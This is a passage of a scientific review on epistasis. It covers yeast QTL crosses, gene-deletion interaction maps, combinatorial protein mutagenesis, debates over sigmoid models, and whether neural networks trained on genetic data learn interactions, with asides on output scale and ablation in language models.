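Forsberg, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for genetic interactions improves modeling of individual quantitative trait phenotypes*, used the same 4,390 strains to test whether a pairwise share of 9 per cent is small enough to ignore interactions when predicting how a particular strain will grow. Many of the known interactions shared a "hub", a locus that interacts with several others. Forsberg and colleagues picked 15 networks, each made up of a hub and five partners. Six loci with two variants each give 64 genotypes, so about 69 strains had each genotype, enough to estimate its average growth directly.

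Additive effects of the six loci explained 28 per cent of trait variance on average, and interactions added only about 5 percentage points. Yet in 14 of the 15 networks, the additive model's prediction was significantly biased for at least one genotype, and in the worst network it was biased for 23 of the 64 genotypes.

That network affects growth on indoleacetic acid, a plant hormone. Its hub contains *GPA1*, a gene involved in the response to mating pheromones. Strains with the vineyard variant at the hub grow about equally well whatever they carry at the other five loci. Strains with the laboratory variant grow worse as they accumulate sensitizing variants, and five of these do much more than five times the harm of one. An additive model has to give each of the five loci a single effect, which is too large for half of the strains and too small for the other half. For the most extreme genotype,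 the additive model's prediction was off by 1.7 standard deviations of the trait.

An error of this size barely lowers the variance explained, because only about one strain in 64 has that genotype. The error accounts for $1.7^2/64$, or about 4.5 per cent, of the trait's variance, and would account for 0.3 per cent if the genotype were one of the 1,024 possible with ten loci. It still matters to a doctor who wants to know which patients are at extreme risk, though a breeder who wants to improve the average can ignore it.

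Adding pairwise terms removed all detectable bias in most networks, although two also needed three-way terms. But pairwise terms made predictions significantly more accurate for at least one genotype in only 5 of the 15 networks, because strains that match at six loci still differ at many others.

### A hundred thousand offspring

Nguyen Ba, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Barcoded bulk QTL mapping reveals highly polygenic and epistatic architecture*, crossed strains from the same two backgrounds and produced about 100,000 offspring. Because measuring so many colonies separately would have been impractical, they gave every strain a unique DNA barcode, let all the strains compete in one culture for 49 generations, and periodically counted the barcodes to see which strains were becoming more common. They repeated this in 18 growth conditions.

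They found between 83 and 185 additive loci per condition and between 42 and 394 pairwise interactions, for a total of 4,469 interactions, or about 1.7 for every additive locus. With only 1,000 strains, the same method found no more than 30 loci for any trait, so larger samples reveal many more loci and interactions. But adding the interactions to the additive model explained only marginally more of the variance in traits within the cross, and a neural network that could represent interactions of any order added about 1 per cent more.

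Interactions mattered more outside the cross. Nguyen Ba and colleagues inserted six vineyard variants into the laboratory strain, singly and in pairs, and measured the new strains in 11 conditions. The additive model systematically overestimated the variants' effects, and adding pairwise terms reduced the squared errors by slightly more than half. Epistasis is a plausible reason for the overestimates. The additive model predicted each variant's effect from its average across the cross's offspring, which are half laboratory strain and half vineyard strain, whereas the experiment measured that effect in a single background that was almost entirely laboratory strain.

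This evidence is limited. The researchers chose variants with large predicted effects, which made them more likely to include variants whose effects were overestimated by chance. They also discarded 4 of the 13 double mutants because the mutants' fitness was far from every prediction. Three of those four had lost the ability to respire, which suggests damage from the procedure rather than epistasis. Even the model with interactions predicted the remaining strains only modestly well.

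### Eight founders

A cross between two strains cannot show how either parent's variants would interact with those of a third. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) crossed eight founder strains from sources such as palm wine, soil and oak bark. After three rounds, they had 9,344 usable strains, each a mosaic of the founders' genomes, and they grew these strains in ten conditions.

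Broad-sense heritability was 95 to 99 per cent. Narrow-sense heritability ranged from 38 per cent on ordinary rich medium to 76 per cent on medium with cadmium. For rich medium, the gap is at least 57 percentage points, several times the pairwise share in Bloom's cross. Epistasis may not account for all of this gap. Bloom and colleagues had warned that subtracting narrow-sense from broad-sense heritability can overestimate interactions, because copies of a strain can resemble each other for other reasons. With eight founders, two-state markers may also miss some additive effects.

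Direct tests found many interactions, but most were weak. Cromie and colleagues took the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes in each condition, 1,200 in all. Of these, 57 per cent were significant, but they explained a median of only 1.5 per cent of variance beyond an additive model. Only the cadmium and galactose conditions had interactions that explained more than 5 per cent, and the maximum was 16.5 per cent.

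They then added pairwise terms for the loci already in their additive models and tested the predictions on strains left out of the fit (cross-validation). They report "little improvement", so most of the gap between the two heritabilities remains unexplained. It could come from many weak interactions, from higher-order ones, or partly from something other than epistasis.

### The galactose pathway

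Yeast growth on the sugar galactose provides an example of a strong interaction whose mechanism geneticists already know. Yeast needs a transporter, Gal2, to take up galactose and a series of enzymes to process it. Three of the enzymes are encoded by neighbouring genes, *GAL1*, *GAL7* and *GAL10*, which behave as a single locus, and another is encoded by *PGM1*. The protein Gal4 switches on the pathway's genes, Gal80 blocks Gal4, and Gal3 blocks Gal80 when galactose is present.

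Two of the eight founders carry broken versions of *GAL3*, each with a different mutation. This one locus explains 42 per cent of the variance in growth on galactose. A third founder, from South African soil, carries a *GAL1/7/10* cluster that came from another yeast species. In strains with the foreign cluster, average growth is the same whether or not *GAL3* works, probably because the circuit no longer controls the foreign genes. The cluster therefore masks *GAL3* in Bateson's sense. It has a very weak effect of its own, so a scan that tests one locus at a time would give little hint of its importance.

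The South African founder also has foreign versions of *GAL2* and *PGM1*. Strains with foreign versions at all three loci grow better on galactose than strains with only native ones. Strains that combine foreign *GAL1/7/10* and *GAL2* with native *PGM1* grow much worse, probably because the early steps of the pathway run faster than the later one and toxic intermediates build up. Earlier work had described this three-locus incompatibility, and Cromie and colleagues added *GAL3* as a fourth locus. The earlier strains came from separate two-parent crosses, none of which combined the foreign cluster with a broken *GAL3*.

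### Allele-dependent stratification

The galactose loci split the strains into three groups, and different genes affect growth in each. Variation in *GAL80* affects growth only if *GAL3* is broken, because a working Gal3 protein stops Gal80 from acting. Variation in *GAL2* has a detectable effect only in strains with a working *GAL3*. Variants at a few loci thus determine which other loci affect the trait, a pattern Cromie and colleagues call allele-dependent stratification.

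They compared an additive model fitted to all the strains with a separate one for each group. The figures show how much each model reduced the unexplained variance compared with predicting the group's mean.

| Group | Share of strains | One model for all strains | Group's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native *GAL1/7/10*, working *GAL3* | 69% | 31% | 32% |
| Native *GAL1/7/10*, broken *GAL3* | 22% | 6% | 27% |
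| Foreign *GAL1/7/10* | 9% | −28% | 40% |

The general model is nearly as good as possible for the largest group but worse than no model for the smallest, a difference that someone who checked only its overall accuracy would not notice.

Stratification is another way to describe epistasis. As Cromie and colleagues point out, a locus that determines which other loci matter is a hub that interacts with each of them. The hubs that Forsberg and colleagues studied also fit this description. Describing the groups can be much simpler than listing the interactions, but expressing the groups as interactions can require higher-order terms. When two loci define three groups, a third locus can have a different effect in each group, and pairwise terms alone cannot represent every such pattern. This may be one reason why pairwise terms improved the whole-population models so little.

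The split can also be gradual. The gene *PCA1* makes a pump that removes cadmium from the cell, and one founder carries a foreign version that appears to make cells fully resistant. Among strains with that version, differences in growth on ordinary medium account for 61 per cent of the variance in growth on cadmium, and the same loci affect growth in both conditions. Among strains with the six weakest versions, the figure is below 9 per cent, and growth on cadmium depends on other loci, including genes for cadmium transport and detoxification. Among strains with an intermediate version, the figure is 28 per cent, and loci from both sets affect growth on cadmium.

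Cromie and colleagues suggest that stratification may be a general feature of complex traits. They propose, for example, that different genes might modify disease risk in people with and without a disabling *CFTR* mutation, which causes cystic fibrosis. The support so far is thin, because their two clear cases involve DNA from other species and the other eight conditions had no interactions of comparable strength.

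Higher-order interactions also occur without foreign DNA. In *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait* (2014), Taylor and Ehrenreich traced an unusual colony shape to five loci. At each locus, they found one gene whose deletion abolished the trait. If a trait needs particular variants at five independent loci, and each variant has a frequency of 0.5, one offspring in 32 will show the trait and an additive model will capture about 16 per cent of its variance.

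### Interactions within the additive variance

The variance shares from a cross also depend on its variants being equally common. Forsberg and colleagues simulated other frequencies for the indoleacetic acid network, using the measured growth of all 64 genotypes. They kept the hub's variants at a frequency of 0.5 and changed the frequencies only at the other five loci. The additive variance due to the hub ranged from 0 to 58 per cent of trait variance. When they simulated loci with the same average effects but no interactions, individual loci contributed 2 to 6 per cent.

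*Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* (Monnahan and Kelly, 2015) examined variants from a single natural population of monkeyflowers in Oregon. Monnahan and Kelly bred nearly identical plants that differed at one or two of seven loci. For 11 pairs of loci, they grew all nine genotypes, since a plant can have zero, one or two copies of a variant at each locus. They found epistasis for all four measured traits, and the interaction effects were typically about as large as the effects of single loci.

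They then calculated the genetic variance these effects would produce in populations with randomly chosen variant frequencies. When all frequencies were equally likely, additive variance made up 60 to 80 per cent of the genetic variance despite the interactions. To find out how much epistasis contributed to the additive variance, they repeated the calculation using only effects measured in the standard line, as if each variant had the same effect in every background. For pistil length, the average additive variance was 0.14 with interactions and 0.08 without. For flower width, it was 0.23 with interactions and 0.29 without. The largest difference was in flowering time, 0.62 against 0.11, but those estimates were the least precise.

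### Deleting two or three genes

Most yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell, at least under favorable laboratory conditions. Geneticists can learn more by deleting two genes at once. The most extreme result is synthetic lethality, in which only the double mutant dies.

To detect less extreme interactions, geneticists compare the double mutant's fitness with an expected value, usually the product of the single mutants' fitnesses. If one deletion reduces growth to 0.8 of normal and another to 0.7, the double mutant should grow at 0.56. Slower growth, such as 0.3, would indicate a negative interaction, and faster growth, such as 0.7, a positive one.

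In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues report constructing more than 23 million double mutants. They identified about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so roughly 4 per cent of pairs interacted. Yeast cannot live without its essential genes, so researchers have to weaken these genes instead of deleting them. Essential genes were the most densely connected hubs in the network.

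Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions*, extended the search to triple mutants by combining 182 double mutants with about 1,200 other mutations. The Boone Lab in Toronto, which hosts the data, reports that the study tested 410,399 double and 195,666 triple mutants and found 9,363 two-gene interactions and 3,196 negative three-gene interactions. A triple mutant counts as a negative interaction only if it grows worse than expected from its single and double mutants. Such counts also depend on the formula used to calculate interactions, as Chitra and colleagues' recalculation showed.

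The three-gene interactions were usually weaker than the two-gene ones and tended to link more distant processes. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that yeast has about 100 times as many three-gene as two-gene interactions. But 6,000 genes form about 2,000 times as many triples as pairs, so by this estimate a random triple is about 20 times less likely to interact than a random pair.

### Redundancy and interaction profiles

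Synthetic lethality often results from redundancy, the OR pattern, so a screen of single deletions would wrongly suggest that neither gene matters. Even a double deletion may not reveal everything. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* describes experiments on *ASF1* and *CAC1*, two partly redundant genes whose proteins help to package DNA. When both are missing, a third protein, Rdh54, compensates and binds more strongly to the packaged DNA. (Researchers have reported similar backup attention heads in language models.)

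A gene's interactions with all other genes form its interaction profile, and genes with similar profiles often work together. Suppose a cell can make an essential substance by either of two pathways. The first needs genes A and B, and the second needs C and D. Deleting A shuts down the first pathway, so deleting B as well does no further harm. Deleting A together with C or D shuts down both pathways and kills the cell. Deleting B together with C or D does the same, so A and B have similar profiles. A geneticist who knew nothing about the chemistry could use these profiles to group A with B and C with D.

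Costanzo and colleagues used profiles in this way to group genes into protein complexes and pathways, then into broader processes and regions of the cell. The evidence for these groupings came from the interactions. A list of single-deletion effects could not have provided it, because all four genes in the example would score zero.

### Why crosses and deletions seem to disagree

Natural variants are mostly mild, because selection tends to remove the seriously harmful ones. A deletion removes a gene's function entirely. Suppose two genes are redundant, and the loss of fitness equals the product of the fractions of function lost at each. Two natural variants that each remove 10 per cent of function will together reduce fitness by 1 per cent, while two deletions will reduce it by 100 per cent. The genes interact in the same way in both cases, but the effect is a hundred times larger with deletions.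 Setting a network component's activation to zero is closer to a deletion than to a natural variant.

Deletion studies also count interactions, whereas crosses usually report variance. Nguyen Ba and colleagues did count interactions in a cross, and found that 2.3 per cent of pairs of loci on different chromosomes interacted, as did 2.9 per cent of pairs on the same chromosome. These figures are not far below the 4 per cent in the deletion map. The comparison is rough, because the thresholds differ and the cross study tested only loci that already had additive effects. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement arises because one design counts interactions and the other usually measures variance.

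Even a lethal interaction can add little or nothing to the variance. If two variants are lethal only in combination and both are rare, hardly any genomes will have both. A cross makes the combination common, but offspring that die never enter the panel of strains, so the measured variance does not include them.

If both designs detect the same biology, their interactions should overlap. Nguyen Ba and colleagues found a small but statistically significant overlap ($p = 0.03$) with earlier deletion screens. The galactose results are more persuasive. Two founders have a *GAL3* gene that no longer works, which is about as severe as a deletion, and *GAL3* is involved in one of the few large interactions that Cromie and colleagues found.

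## Proteins measured in all combinations of mutations

Biochemists can test every combination of mutations in a single protein if they change only a few positions, whereas geneticists will never test every combination of yeast gene deletions. A protein with two possible amino acids at each of $L$ sites has $2^L$ variants, which is 32 for five sites and 65,536 for sixteen. In combinatorial mutagenesis, biochemists make all these variants, usually in one pooled experiment, and measure a phenotype such as binding strength, fluorescence or antibiotic resistance.

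Researchers can calculate interactions of every order from a complete table of this kind. Sixteen sites give 120 pairwise terms, 560 three-way terms and so on, up to a single term for all sixteen. Even with complete data, researchers analysing the same datasets have reached opposite conclusions about how much higher-order interactions matter, largely because they disagree about baselines and measurement scales.

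### Global nonlinearity

A protein switches between a folded and an unfolded state, and usually works only when it is folded. The ratio of folded to unfolded molecules depends on the folding energy. At body temperature, a change of 1.4 kcal/mol alters the ratio tenfold. Suppose the wild type has 100 folded molecules for every unfolded one, and each of four mutations destabilizes the folded state by 1.4 kcal/mol, regardless of which others are present.

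| Mutations | Energy cost (kcal/mol) | Folded : unfolded | Folded fraction | Effect of the latest mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 : 1 | 0.990 | |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10 : 1 | 0.909 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1 : 1 | 0.500 | −0.409 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1 : 10 | 0.091 | −0.409 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1 : 100 | 0.010 | −0.081 |

The energies add exactly, but every pair of mutations interacts when the folded fraction is measured from the wild type. The pairwise term is $0.500 - 0.909 - 0.909 + 0.990 = -0.33$ for all six pairs, about four times the effect of one mutation. The term is zero when the starting variant already has one of the other mutations, and +0.33 when it has two.

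These interactions come from the curve that converts energy into folded fraction. The curve is a sigmoid, S-shaped with a steep middle and flat ends near 0 and 1, so a mutation does little to a protein that is very stable or already unfolded. Geneticists call this global nonlinearity, or nonspecific epistasis, because the same curve applies to all mutations. Specific epistasis is an interaction between particular amino acids, such as two that touch in the folded protein.

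Averaging over backgrounds gives another description of the same sixteen variants, in which the positive and negative pairwise terms cancel, leaving every averaged pairwise coefficient at zero. Single mutations account for 94 per cent of the variance in folded fraction, and three-way terms account for the other 6 per cent. If the experimenter instead takes the logarithm of the ratio of folded to unfolded molecules (the log-odds), all the interactions disappear.

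Researchers rarely know the right curve in advance, but estimating one can improve predictions. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) studied part of a signalling protein called GRB2. They took models trained only on variants with one or two mutations and tested them on other variants, most of which had at least 13. A model that added folding energies and then applied a curve explained 50 per cent of the variance in protein abundance. A model that directly added the mutations' effects on abundance explained 32 per cent and systematically underestimated the effects of combined mutations.

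### Twenty datasets and one sigmoid

Park, Metzger and Thornton, in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024), reanalysed 20 datasets from antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other proteins. Each dataset covered 3 to 16 sites and 32 to 160,000 possible variants. Their model gives each variant a hidden score, the sum of the effects of its amino acids and their interactions. A sigmoid then converts the score into the measured phenotype. The sigmoid has only two adjustable numbers, the lowest and highest possible phenotypes.

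They defined every effect relative to the average of all variants, an approach they call reference-free analysis. They judged each model by how well it predicted variants left out of the fit. The table shows the median share of variance explained across the 20 datasets.

| Terms in the model | Without the sigmoid | With the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Single amino acids | 59% | 92% |
| Single amino acids and pairs | 87% | 96% |
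| Single amino acids, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

With pairwise interactions and the sigmoid, the model explained at least 92 per cent of the variance in every dataset. Its error exceeded a fifth of the phenotype's range for at most 2 per cent of variants, and for none in six datasets. Pairwise interactions still mattered in some proteins, and accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in a green fluorescent protein.

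The sigmoid helped most when many variants were at the edge of the measurable range. The most extreme dataset contains measurements of how strongly 65,536 versions of an antibody, CR9114, bind to influenza B. For 99.9 per cent of them, binding was at the lower limit of measurement. Adding the sigmoid raised the share of variance explained by single amino acids from 1 to 97 per cent, but the higher figure depends on only about 65 variants with measurable binding.

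Park and colleagues also calculated exact terms from a single wild type and used them to predict variants with more mutations. The predictions explained less than 20 per cent of the variance in the median dataset, whether the terms went up to single mutations, pairs or triples. They illustrated the problem with an AND system, in which the squared correlation between the actual outputs and predictions from single effects is 0 if the wild type has neither part, 1/3 if it has one and 2/3 if it has both. They concluded that earlier studies had reported more higher-order epistasis than was needed to explain the data, because those studies had measured from one wild type or had not fully allowed for the curve.

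### The objections

Dupic and colleagues, who had produced several of the datasets, replied to a preprint of this work. They argued that reference-free analysis is equivalent to the least-squares regressions that most of the original studies had used, since both give the same predictions. The exact wild-type terms, by contrast, are sensitive to noise because each depends on very few measurements, and Dupic and colleagues agree that researchers should seldom use them.

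They also objected to the sigmoid. Many of the datasets give binding strength as a free energy, a scale on which one would expect the effects of mutations to add without any transformation. Applying a curve to that scale could hide real interactions. To show this, they simulated a protein with twelve sites, four strong pairwise interactions and no global curve. The simulated phenotypes still followed a curve when plotted against an additive model's predictions. In real data on CR9114 and H1 influenza, they found that variants bunched together at one end of the scale tended to share particular mutations, which pointed to specific interactions.

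Dupic and colleagues also objected that an interaction can be important without explaining much variance. For the H1 dataset, the model that performed best in cross-validation included interactions among up to five sites. Some five-way terms reached 0.5 on a logarithmic scale of binding strength, about a threefold change. Dupic and colleagues estimated the error in these terms at about 0.005.

### The response

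Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, accept that the two kinds of regression give identical predictions and that researchers can convert the terms of one into those of the other, but argue that the terms mean different things. Leaving out higher-order terms distorts the wild-type terms that remain, as in the AND system. Including every term avoids that bias but magnifies noise. In a simulation with no five-way interactions and only a little noise, the estimated five-way terms were much larger than the lower-order ones. Park and colleagues therefore consider it self-contradictory to call higher-order terms widespread and large if they explain almost no variance.

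They also defend using the sigmoid for free energies. Laboratories calculate free energies from measurements that have lower and upper limits, such as fluorescence. In seven of the nine datasets that report free energies, many variants were outside the measurable range. More than 30 per cent of the H1 variants cluster around 9.5 on the binding scale, and none reaches 10. Single and pairwise effects explain 95 per cent of the variance in this dataset with the sigmoid and 87 per cent without it.

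Dupic and colleagues argued that 9.5 could not be the limit, because the same technique gave values above 10 for another antibody. Park and colleagues replied that different antibodies can have different limits. They also repeated their critics' simulation and found that the sigmoid made practically no difference when the model included pairs. In a model without pairs, it made the estimated single effects slightly too large.

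### Mathematics and interpretation

Both sides accept the mathematical point that the regressions give identical predictions. The predictions no longer match if the fit penalises large coefficients, as the published version of the reference-free analysis does, although Park and colleagues report that the penalty is not what makes the proteins look simple. Converting between reference-free and background-averaged terms is easy with two amino acids per site but complicated with twenty.

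A large five-way term can explain very little variance. A five-way term measured from a baseline affects only variants with all five mutations, which is one variant in 32. If five is the highest order in the model, the averaged coefficient is the term divided by 32, so a term of 0.5 contributes $(0.5/32)^2$, or about 0.0002, to the variance.

Noise is also an unlikely explanation for terms of this size. A direct calculation from the same measurement error gives an error nearer 0.03 than 0.005, still far below 0.5. An upper limit on measurable binding is a more serious possibility, because a curve can produce higher-order terms from purely additive effects, as the folding example showed. However, Dupic and colleagues report that applying a logistic curve changed the order of the best model by at most one, which suggests that the limit does not explain all of the higher-order terms. An assay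 with a wider range could test whether there really is a limit at 9.5.

The description of variants that do not bind measurably depends partly on interpretation. In the sigmoid model, versions of CR9114 are bound to H3 influenza 0.04 per cent of the time on average. Each of three amino acids multiplies the ratio of bound to unbound molecules about tenfold, and a variant needs all three to bind measurably. Park and colleagues describe this as three additive effects and a detection limit, but it is also close to a logical AND of the three amino acids.

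Dupic and colleagues prefer an AND-like interpretation for influenza B, in which several mutations do nothing individually but together create a working binding surface. If the effects were additive, most variants would have unrealistically weak binding, far below what the experiment could detect. An additive score followed by a steep sigmoid can reproduce any AND or OR arbitrarily closely, so a good fit alone cannot show which description is right. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape*, a 2025 study of ten antibody sites, acknowledges that it is unclear in advance whether specific interactions or a global curve will describe a system better, and tests both.

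### Interactions that no rising curve can remove

A global sigmoid curve always rises, so it can change the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction. It therefore cannot fully explain sign epistasis, in which a mutation is helpful in one genetic background and harmful in another.

*The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* (2026) gives an example from rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. A variant with three mutations and a variant with one other mutation both had lower fitness than the starting enzyme, but the variant with all four had significantly higher fitness. If the mutations' effects had added together and fitness had always risen with their sum, the variant with all four would have had the lowest fitness of the three.

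A rising curve also leaves the ranking of variants unchanged, so a ranking can reveal interactions whatever the measurement scale. *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* applies this idea to TEM-50, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. The data cover all 16 combinations of its four mutations, tested with 15 antibiotics. The ranking for one antibiotic, cefepime, implied higher-order epistasis. Even complete data on the other 15 variants would not have been enough to predict the fitness of TEM-50. The rankings for the other 14 antibiotics neither implied higher-order epistasis nor ruled it out.

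Such an interaction can strongly affect evolution, which usually adds one mutation at a time. Bacteria with three of the four mutations may resist cefepime only weakly but be one mutation away from much higher resistance. A doctor who knew only the effects of the first three mutations would have no warning of this.

Pairwise interactions can also redirect evolution. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, by Park, Metzger, Thornton and another colleague, found only a small role for higher-order epistasis in a protein that controls genes. But epistasis affected which sequences worked and how many mutations separated sequences with different functions. The paper concludes that this made it easier for new functions to evolve.

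### Larger libraries and more complex functions

Newer experiments have sampled much larger sets of variants. Faure and colleagues combined mutations at 34 sites in GRB2, which gives about 17 billion possible variants, and measured about 129,000 of them. A model that added the mutations' effects on folding energy and used a curve to convert the total to abundance explained 63 per cent of the variance in abundance. Including pairwise interactions raised this to 72 per cent. Replicate measurements had correlations above 0.91, so noise probably does not account for all of the remaining 28 per cent.

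They had also used an additive energy model to choose mutations that would leave the protein folded and working. Nearly all random combinations of ten mutations would have unfolded it, but selecting mutations this way may have favoured ones that combine simply. *Massively parallel genetic perturbation suggests the energetic structure of an amyloid-β transition* (2025) reports similar figures for how quickly amyloid-β, a protein fragment linked to Alzheimer's disease, begins to clump together. Across 42,954 variants, additive energies explained 66 per cent of the variance, and pairwise interactions raised this to 72 per cent.

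*Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships* used neural networks to analyse ten datasets. It found that the contribution of higher-order interactions varied widely and could be important for predicting the function of sequences unlike those in the training data. One reviewer questioned whether a single sigmoid is enough to separate global from specific epistasis.

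The amount of epistasis also depends on what a protein has to do. *Higher-order epistasis drives evolutionary unpredictability toward novel antibiotic resistance* (2025) describes all 55,296 combinations of 18 mutations at 13 sites in TEM-1, a relative of TEM-50. Epistasis was weak when the bacteria were exposed to ampicillin, an antibiotic that TEM-1 already breaks down. Higher-order epistasis was extensive with aztreonam, which was new to the enzyme. Because bacterial growth has upper and lower limits, some of this difference could come from how close the variants were to those limits.

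The contrast is smaller in antibodies. In *Biophysical trade-offs in antibody evolution are resolved by conformation-mediated epistasis* (2026), epistasis explained 22 per cent of the variance in how strongly an antibody bound one strain of the coronavirus, compared with about 10 per cent for two other strains.

*Determinants of metal import and specificity in a bacterial transporter* (2026) argues that studies reporting simple results have often used small proteins and simple phenotypes, such as folding and binding. It found more complex epistasis in a protein that carries manganese into bacteria, a task with many biochemical steps. Park and colleagues also expect that proteins may be more complex if their distant parts regulate one another.

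The choice of mutations may also have made some datasets look simpler. Brooks, Desai and Carlson (*Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes*, 2026) simulated several kinds of genotype-phenotype map. In most of them, choosing mutations that had accumulated during adaptation inflated the variance explained by low-order terms. Several of the antibody datasets in the 2024 reanalysis combine ancestral and evolved amino acids, so they could have this bias. The effect was less clear in the three real datasets that Brooks and colleagues tested. Noise and global nonlinearity probably explained the differences in two of them, while real interactions contributed at least partly in the third.

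The case for simplicity is therefore strongest for binding and similar functions at a limited number of sites, and weaker for proteins acquiring a new function or carrying out several steps.

### Output scale and baseline in neural networks

The folding example also describes a simple kind of neural network. Suppose a language model computes a score, called a logit, for each of two answers, and the probability of the correct answer is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Four components each contribute 2.3 to that difference, and the intact model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. Ablating one component lowers the probability by 0.08, and ablating a second lowers it by a further 0.41. A researcher who measured only probability might conclude that the components back each other up, although each ablation lowers the logit difference by the same amount.

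Effects are not always additive in logits, however. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with neither of two components, 0.3 with either one and 0.5 with both. The two effects on probability add exactly, but the logit differences are −2.20, −0.85 and 0, which gives an interaction of −0.50. **Changing the output scale can create an apparent interaction as well as remove one.** Protein researchers have not settled on one scale. In the datasets that Chitra and colleagues list, fitness is sometimes a variant's relative frequency in a population and sometimes the logarithm of that frequency.

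Neural network researchers can measure an interaction in both probabilities and logits to see whether it depends on the scale. Sign epistasis is more convincing evidence of an interaction, because if ablating a component helps in one background and harms in another, no increasing transformation of the output can make its effects additive.

The baseline matters just as much. In the example with four components, the pairwise term for probability is −0.33 in the intact network, 0 after one ablation and +0.33 after two. Martí-Gómez and McCandlish (2026), in *Inference of fitness landscapes with heterogeneous patterns of epistasis across sites*, derive how this variation between backgrounds depends on higher-order interactions. A researcher who finds that two attention heads interact in the intact network could therefore repeat the measurement after ablating other heads. If the result changes,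 there are higher-order interactions on that output scale.

Testing random combinations of components may be an inefficient way to find these effects. In the influenza B dataset, ten single-amino-acid effects explain 90 per cent of the variance, but Park and colleagues needed about 16,000 random variants to identify them, because almost none of the variants bound measurably. In another antibody dataset of the same size, where nearly all variants were within the measurable range, 99 variants were enough. If ablating half of a network's components usually destroys the behaviour under study, random ablations could be just as uninformative.

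## Neural networks trained on genetic data

Neural networks trained on genetic data are easier to check than language models because the interactions they should learn are sometimes known. In a simulation the researcher chooses the interactions, and for some proteins biochemists have measured them. Researchers can then test whether a flexible network learns these interactions and whether an explanation method recovers them from the trained network. Nobody has a list of the interactions a language model should have learned, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation of the model has missed any.

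### Predicting the effect of changing two genes

Geneticists can raise or lower a gene's activity in human cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They cannot test every pair of genes, so several groups have trained networks to predict the results for untested pairs. Some of these networks are foundation models, first trained on general data from very many cells. The natural baseline is an additive model, which predicts the change for a pair by summing the changes that each perturbation causes alone.

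Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple baselines, and none of the seven did better. To test predictions for pairs of genes, they used data from Norman and colleagues, who had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a human cell line. According to amentiraz's notes on the study, *Simple Perform better*, 5,035 of 124,000 possible interactions (about 4 per cent) were significant. With so few detectable departures from additivity, even a network that had learned all of them could improve on the sum of the single-gene effects in only a small part of the data.

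Later comparisons mostly agree. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established networks across ten datasets. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) counted how often each method beat the additive baseline on held-out pairs. In the Norman data, a transformer beat it in 8 of 75 comparisons, and GEARS, a network designed for this task, never did. In a second dataset with 44 pairs, the transformer beat it on 20 and a network called CPA on 29. No network consistently beat the baseline on both datasets.

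In the Norman data, ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its estimates towards zero, was the most successful alternative to simply summing the individual effects, and beat the sum in 60 of the 75 comparisons. A model can therefore probably beat the sum without representing any particular interaction, for instance by predicting that combined effects are usually somewhat smaller than the sum.

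*OCCAM* (2026) reports that at least one network now predicts better overall than the additive baseline, on 111 held-out pairs from the same data. The network's advantage in correlation was 0.026 for the 36 least additive pairs and 0.013 for the 36 most additive ones, as expected if it had learned some interactions. But sorting pairs by their measured departure from the baseline also selects pairs for which the baseline was wrong by chance, so part of the difference may come from noise.

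Which model performs best also depends on the metric. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) found the additive model competitive on the Norman data and suggested that many interactions in them are weak, but its own network better preserved variation among individual cells. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the dispute as unsettled because foundation models do better on some newer metrics.

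### A design method without a baseline

In 2026, Tran and colleagues published MULTI-evolve, a method for designing more active proteins. It trains neural networks on single and double mutants, then uses the networks to choose combinations of five or more mutations. Tran and colleagues credited the method's success to learned epistasis but did not compare the networks with an additive model.

Visani, Verma and DeWitt made that comparison in *Additivity is all you need?* (DeWitt Lab, 2026). They fitted a linear regression to MULTI-evolve's training data and used it to predict the activity of the enzyme APEX with every available combination of five to nine mutations. The regression's predictions had a correlation above 0.999 with MULTI-evolve's. Results for the other two proteins were similar. MULTI-evolve's networks did no better than the regression on held-out variants, and they did not reproduce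 the epistasis in their training data.

Tran and colleagues also reported that predictions improved when they added double and then triple mutants to a training set of single mutants. They took this as evidence that the networks were learning epistasis, but more data also improves an additive model. Suppose ten mutations have purely additive effects and each measurement has a typical error of 1 unit. If a biochemist measures only the ten single mutants, the prediction for a combination of five will typically be off by 2.2 units. Measuring all 45 double mutants as well reduces the error to about 0.6, because each mutation now appears in ten measured variants instead of one. The DeWitt Lab reports that an additive model reproduced the published trend.

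The criticism implies that ranking the single mutations and combining the best ones, as protein engineers have done for decades, would have produced much the same designs. It does not invalidate the designed proteins or show that these proteins lack epistasis. In *Complex claims require simple baselines*, Brüne (2026) reports that the critics more broadly recommend running baselines like this ranking method before claiming that a model has learned epistasis.

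### How much data a network needs

Simulations can show whether a network fails to learn interactions that exist. In Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025), Sandler and York simulated populations of 1,000 to 1,000,000 individuals with one copy of each gene. Between 16 and 6,326 loci affected each trait, and the additive share of genetic variance ranged from 15 to 100 per cent. They compared, on held-out individuals, a network with two hidden layers and a linear regression.

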